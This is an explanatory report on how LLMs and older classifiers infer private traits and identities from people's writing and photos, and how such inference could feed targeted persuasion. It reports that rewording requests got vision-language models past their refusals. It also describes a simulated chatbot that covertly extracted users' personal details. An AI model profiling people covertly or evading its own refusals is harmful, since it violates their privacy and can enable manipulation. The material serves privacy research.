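# Population-level inference as a source of persuasive and manipulative power in AI

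## What is population-level inference, and how does it work?

Population-level inference means guessing an undisclosed fact about one person from patterns learned on other people. The fact, or trait, might be the person's age, income, illness, personality type or political views. In one example, a commuter complains on an online forum about a nasty intersection, writing "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn." In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave this comment to OpenAI's GPT-4, a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions and hold conversations. Although the comment names no city, GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, citing the hook turn as a traffic manoeuvre particular to that city. The comment is synthetic, written to resemble real posts without exposing anyone, but the paper also tested LLMs on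 real Reddit profiles.

Population-level inference is older than LLMs. Since the 1970s, survey statisticians have studied a version of it called imputation, in which they fill in answers that respondents left blank (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022, *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*). Few people saw imputation as a threat to privacy. But LLMs can make the same kind of guess from ordinary writing, at low cost, about people who never answered a survey.

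### The three ingredients

Population-level inference requires a group of people with known traits, a learned relation between those traits and some visible features, and a target whose features are also visible.

The reference population is the people whose data the model learned the pattern from. They often supply the labels themselves. In 2020, Tigunova and colleagues labelled more than 300,000 Reddit users with profession, hobby, family status, age and gender by searching for posts where users stated these attributes outright. *SPARC* (2026) describes that dataset and extends this kind of inference from written posts to transcribed speech.

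Inferences are much more accurate with more reference data. Jayaraman and Evans trained a model to pick out Hispanic people in a large data set from their other recorded attributes, and counted how many of its 100 most likely candidates were Hispanic. With 5,000 reference records, about 62 were. With 500 records the number fell to 39, and with 50 records it fell to 24. Adding access to the inner workings of a model trained on the same population raised the 50-record result from 24 to 50. A trained model can therefore let people use a pattern without having the data it was learned from.

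The learned relation is a conditional probability, which is how likely each value of the trait is given the observed features. The guesser picks the most likely value. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, show that simple classifiers can do this. They collected chat-like text fragments from writers whose personality type, country of origin or gender they knew, turned each fragment into a list of numbers, and trained the classifiers on these lists. The classifiers often beat a naive guess, though how well they did depended on the topic of the text and on the trait.

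With a ready-made LLM, the guesser can skip that training and, as Staab and colleagues point out, no longer has to collect a data set. The model picked up the relations while learning to predict text, and its reference population is everyone whose writing was in the training data. Some of what it learned is closer to general knowledge than to statistics about people. For example, GPT-4 could have learned about hook turns from a road guide. Regional slang is different, because a model can learn which phrases go with which place only from the habits of many speakers. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (October 2026) describes the inference of author traits from text as well established, though it also documents how six leading models misjudged an author's age.

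The target need not belong to the reference population. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Mr. S, a 40-year-old smoker. Medical studies finished before he was born showed that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that he smokes can conclude that his risk is raised. The paper's other example is a method that predicts a person's ethnicity from surname and address, using census figures on where each ethnic group lives and which surnames are common in it. If the person moves across the country, the prediction may change even though their ethnicity has not. Everyone with the same combination of features gets the same prediction.

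Researchers disagree about what to call this kind of inference. Han and Wang, in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, use the term "non-independent reasoning" for learning about one record from other records, and treat it as a possible disclosure. Bun and colleagues call it science in their defense of differential privacy (a guarantee that the output of an analysis hardly depends on whether any one person's record was included). Jayaraman and Evans count it as a privacy risk whenever the model makes a guess about an individual more accurate, whether or not that individual's record was in the training data. Both camps agree on how the inference works, which is what matters to a persuader, because a company can send Mr. S an advertisement for worried smokers whichever camp is right.

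### Bayes' rule and the 2% example

How far a visible feature should move a guess depends on the base rate, the share of the population that has the trait before anything is known about the individual. Bayes' rule gives the relation. In words: the probability that a person has the trait, given the feature, is the share of people who have both the trait and the feature, divided by the share who have the feature at all. In symbols, with T for the trait and F for the feature:

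P(T | F) = P(F | T) × P(T) / ( P(F | T) × P(T) + P(F | not T) × P(not T) )

Suppose that 2% of people have some illness, and that a test applied to their online posts is right for 90% of those who have it and for 90% of those who do not. Among 10,000 people, 200 have the illness and the test flags 180 of them. The other 9,800 are healthy, but the test wrongly flags a tenth of them, which is 980 people. It flags 1,160 people in all, of whom 180 are ill:

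P(T | F) = (0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.116 ≈ 15.5%

In this example, a test that is right nine times in ten is wrong about more than five in six of the people it flags. The healthy group is so much larger that even a small error rate within it produces far more false positives than true ones. Accuracy, the share of all guesses that are right, doesn't reveal this problem. A rule that declared everyone healthy would be 98% accurate but would find no cases. Jayaraman and Evans found the same problem with published methods for inferring hidden attributes. In three of four settings, always guessing the most common value beat three of the methods they tested. They instead used positive predictive value, the share of positive guesses that are correct, which is 15.5% in the example.

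A 15.5% chance of illness is weak evidence about one person, so an employer or insurer who acted on the flag would usually be wrong. A persuader, however, is deciding where to send messages. Writing to everybody takes 50 messages for each ill person reached. Writing only to the flagged group takes between six and seven, because the illness is almost eight times as common there as in the whole population, and it still reaches 180 of the 200 ill people. An advertiser does not need to be right about anyone in particular, provided that a message to the wrong person does the advertiser little harm. The advantage shrinks when wrong guesses cause offence or lead to complaints.

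Combining clues also strengthens an inference. The odds of illness before the test are 1 to 49. Ill people are nine times as likely as healthy people to be flagged, so a flag multiplies the odds by nine, and they become 9 to 49. A second clue of the same strength would bring the probability to about 62% and a third to about 94%, if each clue were independent of the others among the ill and among the healthy. Clues in one person's posts are rarely independent. A post about a symptom and a post about the medicine for it are partly the same evidence, so the real gain is smaller. A single clue can also be strong enough to overcome a low base rate. Few forum users live in Melbourne, but people elsewhere so rarely complain of waiting for a hook turn that a user who does probably lives there.

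### Memorization, re-identification and disclosure

A model can also expose something about a person in ways other than population-level inference, and these need different remedies. *Position: Privacy is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) distinguishes them in its classification of privacy incidents involving LLMs.

A model memorizes when it stores and repeats particular records from its training data. Mireshghallah and Li report that the December 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a web archive that developers use to train models, contained about 12,000 working passwords and access keys. A model that printed one of them would be repeating a memorized record. Staab and colleagues note that memorization can expose only what was in the training data, whereas inference works on any text that someone gives the model. Yet research has concentrated on memorization. Of 1,322 papers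 on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, Mireshghallah and Li classified 48.4% as being about training data leakage and 5.8% as being about inferring traits.

Re-identification means finding out which named person an anonymous record or account belongs to. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, removed the direct identifiers from their profiles, and had an LLM agent with web search try to identify them. The agent named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly. These users had not hidden their identities, and the researchers warn that most pseudonymous accounts would be harder to identify. They describe the work as two steps, profiling the writer and then matching the profile to a known person. Profiling can draw on population-level inference,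 but matching needs a record of that individual. Base rates also matter, because if the writer is probably not among the candidates, most of the names an agent proposes will be false.

When information is disclosed, people can read it directly and don't have to guess. For example, more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's chatbot Grok became searchable on the open web after users pressed a button to share them, apparently without meaning to make them public.

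A person can ask a company to take down a shared chat and can change a leaked password, but an inferred trait may not have existed as a record anywhere until someone asked for it. In the student essay *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, Ogbogu (2026) distinguishes the information a system holds from its capability to infer, and argues that rights to correct or delete data are poorly suited to that capability.

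### Persuasion and manipulation

Broadly, persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication. Experiments usually measure it in this sense, because they record whether an opinion changed but not how. Philosophers often use the word more narrowly. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines rational persuasion as trying to influence people by offering reasons they can think about and evaluate. Coercion leaves people only one rational course of action. In both cases, the target usually knows what is going on.

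They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how people decide. An influence is covert if the target is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying. A manipulator may lie, but can also play on desires, emotions or mental shortcuts without saying anything false. They apply the same test to "nudges", which are changes to the setting of a choice that steer people one way. A nutrition label is not manipulative because it informs openly, but putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is, even if the benefit justifies it.

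Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation need not be hidden. In one of his examples, Zaire works in online marketing and knows exactly how targeted advertising works. As she nears 30, she sees more and more ads for baby products. She had no plans for children, and although she recognizes the campaign, she begins to doubt her decision. Klenk also objects that the hidden-influence view makes too much depend on the victim. If a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it, the view implies that no manipulation took place. Susser and colleagues can reply that the salesman attempted manipulation, because they distinguish attempted from successful manipulation. That reply does not help with Zaire, who noticed the influence and was still moved by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) observes that nagging, peer pressure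 and guilt trips raise the same difficulty.

Klenk's own view is that manipulators want someone to do, think or feel something, and choose their method without regard to whether it shows that person any reasons for doing so. He first called this careless influence, but renamed it the indifference view in *Rethinking Manipulation* because "careless" suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan with great care. The account is broad enough to cover parents who steer small children without explaining themselves. Klenk accepts this because he does not think manipulation is always wrong.

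Philosophers have not agreed on what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia sorts most theories into those that see it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and finds unsolved problems in each. A workable definition for judging AI systems is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgment, often without their noticing. The definition says "often" because people sometimes do notice, as in the Zaire case. On this definition, inferring a trait is not manipulative in itself. A clinic that guesses that Mr. S smokes could give him reasons to quit by sending him the figures on cancer, along with an offer of help. A seller of worthless remedies could use the same guess to frighten him into buying.

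### The chain from data to influence

For population-level inference to give anyone power over a stranger, several things have to happen in order:

data → model → inferred trait → chosen message → changed belief or act

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, claimed in 2016 to have built most of this chain. According to Susser and colleagues, the firm said it combined personality profiles from online quizzes with information about social media use, and designed advertisements to appeal to voters with particular traits, such as openness or extraversion. The quiz-takers served as the reference population and the voters as targets. Success at the earlier steps would not show that the advertisements changed any votes.

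A good inference about who has a trait may add little persuasive power if the message also works on people without the trait. In the 2% example, suppose a message persuades 4% of people with the trait and nobody else. It succeeds with 0.08% of recipients if sent to everyone and 0.62% if sent only to the flagged group, which is the full gain of almost eight times. If the message also persuades 2% of people without the trait, those rates become 2.04% and 2.31%, so the same inference adds little.

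A sender can also persuade people without tailoring the message to an inferred trait. A model that has learned what persuades most people could write one strong message for everybody.

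## How does a more capable model change what can be inferred?

Using data to influence people depends on inferring their traits, and more capable models have made that inference much easier. A classifier of the early 2010s guessed one trait from one kind of record, after training on people who had disclosed the trait. An LLM can guess many traits from ordinary writing or photographs, without a training set for any of them and at a small fraction of the cost of a human profiler. It is less clear how much accuracy has risen since 2023, because no published test appears to have compared several generations of leading models on the same trait-inference task.

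### One classifier for each trait

The best-known early demonstration used Facebook Likes, the marks of approval that users gave to pages about things such as musicians, brands and films. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, gathered the Likes of 58,466 American volunteers, most of whom had also taken a personality test through a Facebook app. They built a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, then compressed each row into 100 numbers based on which Likes tended to occur together. They fitted a separate regression to predict each trait from these numbers. They held back a tenth of the volunteers at a time, so that every prediction was for someone whose answer had not been used to fit the regression.

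The model scored 95% at distinguishing African Americans from white Americans, 93% for men and women, 88% for gay and straight men, 85% for Democrats and Republicans, and 75% for lesbian and straight women. It scored 60% at predicting whether a user's parents had separated before the user turned 21, where guessing would score 50%.

These percentages are AUC values, meaning the probability that the model ranks two people correctly when given one from each group, not the share of people it classifies correctly. In real use the model isn't given such pairs, and base rates matter again. In the sample, 4.3% of men counted as gay because their profiles listed an interest only in men. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 88% allows a cut-off that classifies roughly 80% of each group correctly. Among 10,000 men, that cut-off would flag 344 of the 430 gay men along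 with 1,914 straight men, so only about 15% of the flags would be correct.

Few of the useful Likes were obviously related to the trait they predicted. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on popular pages that were each weakly informative, such as Britney Spears. One of the best predictors of high intelligence was a Like for curly fries. A human profiler would probably not have guessed that, but a regression fitted to thousands of Likes and the users' test scores could find it.

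For traits measured on a scale, Kosinski and colleagues reported correlations between predicted and actual values, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.75 for age, 0.43 for openness to experience, 0.39 for intelligence and 0.17 for satisfaction with life. The openness figure was close to 0.50, the correlation between people's openness scores when they took the personality test twice. It came that close partly because the model predicted openness well and partly because a 20-item test measures openness poorly.

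In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell compared such predictions with the judgments of people who knew the target. The study used 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. Predictions from Likes correlated with personality at 0.56, against 0.49 for ratings by the volunteers' Facebook friends. According to Stanford's business school, only a spouse came close to the computer. The computer's predictions accounted for 31% of the variation between people and the friends' ratings for 24% (the squares of the correlations). Later work suggests that 0.56 is at the high end. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis that puts the correlation between digital traces and the five main personality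 traits at 0.29 to 0.40, and another with an average of about 0.3.

All this work depended on labels, so anyone who wanted to guess another trait had to find enough people willing to disclose it. Kosinski and colleagues knew the age of 52,700 volunteers but the drug use of only 856 and the parents' history of only 766, and they had to use a simpler model for small groups.

### Eight traits from one request

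Staab and colleagues replaced the separate classifiers with one request to an LLM. They sampled 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments, written between 2012 and early 2016 in 381 communities where people were likely to reveal something about themselves. They gave each profile's comments, without the community names, to nine LLMs, which produced up to three guesses for each of eight traits.

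Accuracy rose with model size. Llama-2 7B, a model from Meta with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), was right on its first guess 51% of the time. The 70-billion-parameter version reached 66% and GPT-4 reached 85.5%, or 95.2% when any of its three guesses could count. GPT-4's results varied by trait, as did the number of profiles on which the researchers could test it:

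| Trait | Labels tested (of 520 profiles) | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% |
| Age (within five years) | 120 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% |

Deleting the obvious clues was only partly effective. The researchers ran the comments through a commercial anonymization tool from Microsoft, which blanked out the places, people, organizations, dates, ages and sums of money that it detected. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%. The tool worked best where the writer had more or less stated the trait. At the easiest of five difficulty levels, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9%, while at the hardest it fell only from 69.2% to 61.5%, though very few labels were that hard. In one of the paper's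 synthetic examples, the writer complains about seats on public transport in a dense mixture of English and local slang. A reader who knows the slang can still tell that the writer lives in Singapore, because blanking out place names leaves the slang untouched. Newer anonymization methods rewrite the text itself.

### What the 85.5% measures

The right answers in this test were the researchers' judgments, which nobody checked with the Reddit users. The researchers read each profile, wrote down the traits they could infer, and rated their certainty from 1 to 5. They could see the names of the communities and, for hard cases, use a search engine. Only labels with a certainty of at least 3 counted.

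The 85.5% is therefore a rate of agreement with careful human readers. To check the labels, the researchers had a second person label about a quarter of the data set. The two people agreed on 222 of the 246 labels that both were fairly certain about, and GPT-4 scored 92.7% on those 222. Careless labeling is thus unlikely to be a problem, but the check cannot rule out an error that both readers and the model share. If all three assume that a writer interested in cars is a man, they will agree on the wrong label for a woman who likes cars.

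A larger problem is that the test left out most of the possible answers. With 520 profiles and eight traits there were 4,160 of these, and the researchers had usable labels for 1,066, about a quarter. The 92.7% for place of birth is based on 41 people. For the other 479, the human readers either had no answer or were not certain enough of it. The score would have been the same whether GPT-4 could infer some of those birthplaces from patterns that people do not notice, as the Facebook regression did with curly fries, or guessed confidently and wrongly about all of them. The result shows that an LLM can do most of what a patient human profiler can do, but not how often it would be right about a randomly chosen person.

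For age and sex, later work has better answers to check a model's guesses against. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) used 208 Reddit users who had declared their age and sex in the labels Reddit lets people attach to their usernames. The researchers removed comments that disclosed the answer directly, leaving 93,591. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the single-request method of Staab and colleagues was right in 92.1% of cases, although it failed on seven users whose histories were too long for it. So the high scores for age and sex are not just a product of human labelling. However, people who display their age and sex may write more openly than others. Income, education and place of birth have had no comparable check on real posts.

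### Inference without labelled data

Staab and colleagues ran two further tests in which the correct answers did not come from their own reading. One used US census records of people living in New York who were born abroad. GPT-4 had to guess one trait, such as income, from a few facts about each person, such as area, occupation and citizenship status, without any examples to learn from. For comparison, the researchers trained a conventional classifier for each trait on about 100,000 records. GPT-4 almost matched these classifiers on place of birth, income and sex, and it clearly beat always guessing the most common answer on all five traits.

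This is a very pure case of population-level inference because the records contained no writing style or slang. GPT-4 could do well only if it had learned in training roughly how income, occupation, origin and neighbourhood are related among Americans.

The other test came from a 2018 competition to infer the sex of Twitter users from 100 tweets each. The best entry that used only English text had trained on 3,000 labelled users and was right 82.2% of the time. GPT-4 correctly inferred the sex of 1,715 of 1,900 users, or 90.2%, with no training on the task. The comparison is loose because the researchers had no access to the competition's final test set and tested GPT-4 on part of the training set. The tweets were also public, so some may have been in GPT-4's training data.

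Even if an LLM is only as accurate as a trained classifier, a company can now use it to guess another trait by asking a different question about the same text, without training a new classifier.

### Photographs and speech

*Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to photographs, using models that accept images as well as text. The researchers collected pictures from Reddit that mostly showed no people, such as rooms and kitchens, and attached 554 labels for traits of the people who posted them. The best of seven models inferred 77.6% of the labels correctly, and accuracy closely followed the models' general capability. Letting a model enlarge parts of a picture that it picked out as promising raised its accuracy on precise location from 59.2% to 65.8%. Some models refused up to 54.5% of plainly worded requests,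 but rewording the requests overcame the refusals.

In one example, a student's room has a Green Bay Packers logo on the wall, and the model infers that the occupant lives in Wisconsin. This inference relies on a pattern among other people, that most fans of a local football team live near it, and would be wrong for a fan who had moved to Texas. People labeled the pictures by looking at them, just as people labeled the text in the Reddit study, but here the researchers also read the posters' comments and dropped any label that the comments contradicted.

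*The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) studies collections of pictures rather than single ones. It presents a data set of thousands of annotated photographs and a system that compares several images of one person's life to infer less visible traits, including health and psychological characteristics. These traits are also harder to verify than a location.

There is much less evidence on speech. The SPARC data set uses transcripts, so it tests what models can infer from a speaker's words. A voice also carries accent, pitch and hesitation, but tests of what current general-purpose models can infer from those are hard to find.

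### Weak clues in long histories

A single post is rarely enough to establish anything about the person who wrote it. In the Facebook study, even one random Like made predictions better than guessing, and each further Like improved them by less than the one before. LLMs can similarly combine clues from free-form text, such as a complaint about rent in one post, a university deadline in another, and a first job in a third.

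The amount of text a model could take in at once used to limit what it could infer. Staab and colleagues capped each profile at about 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to fit every model they tested. Llama-2 could hold 4,096 tokens, while Gemma-4 12B, a small open model from Google, can hold 262,144.

Khan and colleagues measured how widely the evidence for a personal trait is spread across a Reddit user's posts. Their system links each guess to the posts that support it, which made up about 3% of the typical user's history. GPT-4o recovered the trait in 51.9% of cases when given only those posts, against 7.5% when given the same number of random posts. The system's success rate with the whole history was 84.6%. A small share of the posts therefore contains much of the evidence, but the rest of the history adds a good deal.

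People also leave clues through software that writes for them. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *InferPriv*, gave AI assistants access to invented users' personal records and had them send routine messages, such as hotel bookings. For a user with diabetes, the assistant did not mention the condition but asked for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. When told to protect privacy, three of the five models tested named the sensitive trait in fewer than 1% of cases. A second LLM, which read only the messages and had three guesses, still identified the trait in 16% to 25% of cases. Those figures count a case if any of five versions of the message revealed the trait, and they exclude guesses that would have been right without the clues.

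A chatbot can also draw out the clues it needs. Staab and colleagues simulated one that chatted pleasantly while trying to learn a user's age, sex and place of residence. Over 224 conversations, its guesses were right 59.2% of the time, even though the simulated users had instructions not to reveal these facts. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users because the researchers thought it unethical to try this on real people. Real users might be more guarded or more talkative.

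### The cost of a profile

Labelling the 520 Reddit profiles took about 112 hours of human work, or roughly 13 minutes each. Staab and colleagues estimate that one person using a script to send GPT-4 many requests at once can do the job 240 times faster and 100 times more cheaply than one person labelling by hand. For photographs, Tömekçe and colleagues estimate that a model is 480 times faster and about 117 times cheaper than human labelling.

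One person spending 13 minutes on each profile would need more than 100 working years to get through a million of them. A model working at 240 times that speed would need a little over five weeks. Before LLMs, a person whose posts gave away their age and city was still fairly safe unless somebody had a reason to spend a quarter of an hour on them in particular. Lermen and colleagues make this argument about identifying people, where the models use signals that a skilled investigator would also recognize but need less time and money to do the work.

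Low cost matters even more to a persuader than to a detective. In the 2% example, a flag that was usually wrong still helped an advertiser decide where to send messages. Such a guess may be worth making for a fraction of a cent, though not if someone has to spend 13 minutes on it.

### Are bigger and newer models better at it?

The link between capability and accuracy is less consistent than the climb from 51% to 85.5% suggests. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 525 synthetic texts that Staab and colleagues had released. The larger model did better within the Llama-2 and Qwen3 families, but size was a poor guide across families. Llama-2 13B did substantially worse than several smaller models, and Gemma-4 12B beat Qwen3 14B.

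Training data may explain part of this. The Qwen3 models were trained on 36 trillion tokens and the Llama-2 models on 2 trillion, and models with more training data generally scored higher. But the models differ in many other ways, and Makhlouf and colleagues do not claim to have isolated a cause. The comparisons within families are also weak evidence, since each involves only two models of different sizes. And Gemma-4 12B, one of the ten models tested, judged the free-text answers, including its own.

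This is the nearest thing to a comparison of model generations, since its ten models range from Llama-2 (2023) to Gemma-4 (2026), but all ten are small and the texts are artificial. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (Seki and Tahara, 2026) compared two versions of GPT-5.2, one quick and one that reasons at length. Fifteen Japanese ChatGPT users rated what each version had inferred about them from past conversations, and they gave high marks to 71% of the quick version's inferences and 72% of the reasoning version's. With 15 people, the study could have missed a real difference, and people's ratings of a flattering or vague description of their own personality are weak evidence that it is accurate.

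There are long trend lines for a related task. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 72 models from roughly the past two years could tell if a person or an AI had written a text and if a person or an AI had supplied its ideas. GPT-4o got both right 27% of the time, and the best current models do so 91% of the time. Trait inference may have improved as much, but the 2023 test could show little of that improvement because GPT-4 already agreed with the human labels 85.5% of the time. A model that matched people at reading traits and one that was much better than them would both score close to 100%.

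### From traits to names

A combination of enough traits can identify a person. Staab and colleagues cite an estimate that location, sex and date of birth are enough to identify half of the US population. Inferred traits are usually less precise, such as an age within five years instead of a date of birth. Naming someone tends to require more specific facts, such as an employer or an unusual project.

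In the Hacker News test described earlier, the profiles still contained facts of this kind, and the search cost between $1 and $4 per person. In a larger test, Lermen and colleagues tried to find the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. They required 99% of the proposed matches to be correct. A method adapted from older work on anonymous film ratings found 0.1% of the owners. Comparing LLM-written summaries for similarity found 4.4%. When an LLM also reasoned about the closest candidates, the share rose to 45.1%.

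The effect of capability is easier to see here. With less reasoning effort, the same model found 36.0% at the strict standard. At a looser standard of 90% correct, the extra effort made no difference, so it helped by separating near-certain matches from merely plausible ones. Increasing the pool from 1,000 candidates to 89,000 lowered the share of people found at the looser standard only from 68.3% to 55.2%. But every LinkedIn profile in the test had a matching account in the pool, which a real searcher could not count on.

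People were easier to identify when they had written more about the same subjects. In another test, Lermen and colleagues split each Reddit user's comments about films into two artificial accounts and tried to match them. They succeeded for 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both halves, and for 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

Desai and colleagues gave a model one text and asked who wrote it, with no web access, list of candidates or other writing samples. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of 15,136 peer reviews for a 2020 machine learning conference, although neither the reviews nor their authorship had been public. It also identified the account behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier, did so for 49% of the reviews and 17% of the comments.

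The model succeeds when its training data included other writing by the same person, so most of what these results measure is not population-level inference. Fable 5.2 named the author of 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in a community over the past year, but only 2% of comments by users with no earlier activity there. The researchers also asked the model how familiar it was with each conference reviewer's name. It identified the reviewer for 76% of the reviews by people it rated most familiar and for none of those by people it rated unknown. More reasoning helped mainly with people the model knew a little. For Reddit accounts in this group, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest.

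Trait inference can still help a model identify someone. In one case, Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer of a paper on economic growth and happiness. Its explanation cited the reviewer's British spelling, slightly non-native grammar and description of their own field. Patterns learned from many writers let a model use such clues to narrow the candidates to a few specialists, but choosing among them requires knowledge of the individuals.

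The finding also raises a doubt about the older trait studies. Staab and colleagues checked whether their models had memorized the Reddit comments by having them continue 720 of the longer ones, and found little memorization beyond well-known jokes, quotations and web addresses. That check would miss a model that had learned where a user lived from the user's other posts. GPT-4 was probably much worse than Fable 5.2 at recognizing writers, but a newer model tested on the same profiles might score higher partly because it recognizes them. To compare generations cleanly, researchers would need people who report their own traits and whose writing is in no model's training data.

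## Where do the inferences fail, and does a better model fix them?

Even a model that reads text perfectly will guess some people's traits wrongly. The features may carry too little information about the trait, the reference population may differ from the target population or be too small to show the pattern, or the model may reason badly from good information. A more capable model can fix errors of reasoning, but it needs better data to correct for an unsuitable reference population, and it must find new features if the existing ones are uninformative.

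### The lowest possible error

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, split the error of any prediction into two parts. With T for the trait, F for the features and g(F) for the guess:

E[(T − g(F))²] = E[Var(T | F)] + E[(g(F) − E[T | F])²]

The left side is the average squared error. The first term on the right is how much the trait varies among people with the same features. Lundberg and colleagues call it irreducible error because it does not depend on the guess. The second term, learning error, is how far the guess is from the true average for those people. Unsuitable data and bad reasoning both add to learning error.

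Suppose men write 70% of posts of a certain kind, and count a man as 1 and a woman as 0. The best forecast for every such writer is 0.7, which has an average squared error of 0.21. Anyone who must name one sex does best to say "man" and will be wrong 30% of the time. A model trained on a forum where men write 90% of such posts will forecast 0.9, which has an error of 0.25. A model that wrongly treats such posts as more typical of women and forecasts 0.3 has an error of 0.37. Better data or better reasoning can reduce both models' errors to 0.21 but not below it.

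This floor applies to every model because, as *As good as it gets?* points out, an algorithm must make identical predictions for identical inputs. Only a change in the inputs can lower it, and a more capable model can sometimes use new kinds of input. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that LLM analysis of essays by Britons born in 1958 predicted their cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessment. A conventional survey model could not have used the essays.

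### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 contest, tested how well many different methods could predict life outcomes from rich data. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes how 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families when a child was 15, including the child's grades, eviction and a caregiver's job loss. The teams had 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They were also given the actual outcomes for half of the families and had to predict the rest.

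The organizers scored the entries by R², on which 0 means no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 means perfect. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a model with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and her education, all at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or a close proxy. Even the two most different entries made predictions that were closer to each other than the best entry's predictions were to the truth, which suggests that the errors did not come only from the teams' choice of method.

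Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 families from the study. The best model had predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4 for a boy they call Charles, who reported 1.75. Charles attended an online school, and that term he had moved his lessons to the basement, where he often played video games. His mother stopped this and his grades recovered. Nothing recorded by age nine could have revealed this. A girl called Hennessey had said at nine that she was "not very close" to her mother. This was the lowest answer available, so the data could not distinguish a distant relationship from hers, which involved physical fights and calls to the police.

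The models had thousands of variables but only about 2,100 families to learn from, so they must have had a good deal of learning error. The low scores therefore do not show that nearly all of the error was irreducible. The task was also harder than most trait inference, because six years of events lay between the data and the outcome, whereas a persuader usually wants to know something that is already true of the target.

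### Has later work done better?

Better models apparently do not fix the failures when they are trained on the same data. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, extended the exercise to 484 outcomes at age 15 and trained up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over a regression on a single variable was 0.01. On outcomes that the Challenge had also covered, their scores were similar to the winners'. Some lasting characteristics were much easier to predict, with an R² of 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. They used standard machine learning methods and did not test LLMs.

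Results are more optimistic for some other data and outcomes. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) describes life2vec, a model that treats a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a sentence as a sequence of words. The researchers trained it on Danish registers covering about six million people and had it predict which people aged 30 to 55 would die within four years. It scored 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, 11% better than the methods they compared it with.

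In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) adapted an LLM with 24 billion parameters to the life histories of about 65,000 people in a German survey. Given part of a history, the LLM correctly predicted both the next event and the person's age at that event in 35.3% of cases, compared with 15.0% for the best conventional method. The gap was much smaller for the type of event alone (61.6% compared with 58.2%), so the LLM's main advantage was in predicting timing.

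A Dutch contest compared old and new methods on the same task. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict*, report how 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. The best model using national registers learned from about four million people. It found 64% of those who went on to have a child (its recall), and 55% of the people it picked out did have one (its precision). The F1 score combines the two:

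F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.55 × 0.64 / (0.55 + 0.64) ≈ 0.59

That model was a conventional one built from decision trees. An adapted version of life2vec and an adapted LLM each scored 0.57. The entries date from 2024, so a current LLM might do better, but adding more data helped little beyond about 100,000 people.

A model trained on survey data did better, with an F1 of 0.76, although it had outcomes for only 987 people. This was partly because more people in the survey sample had children. After a correction for that difference, the survey model scored 0.63, still slightly ahead of the registers, which had millions more records. Its advantage came largely from a question asking people whether they intended to have children, which on its own gave an F1 of 0.64 before the correction.

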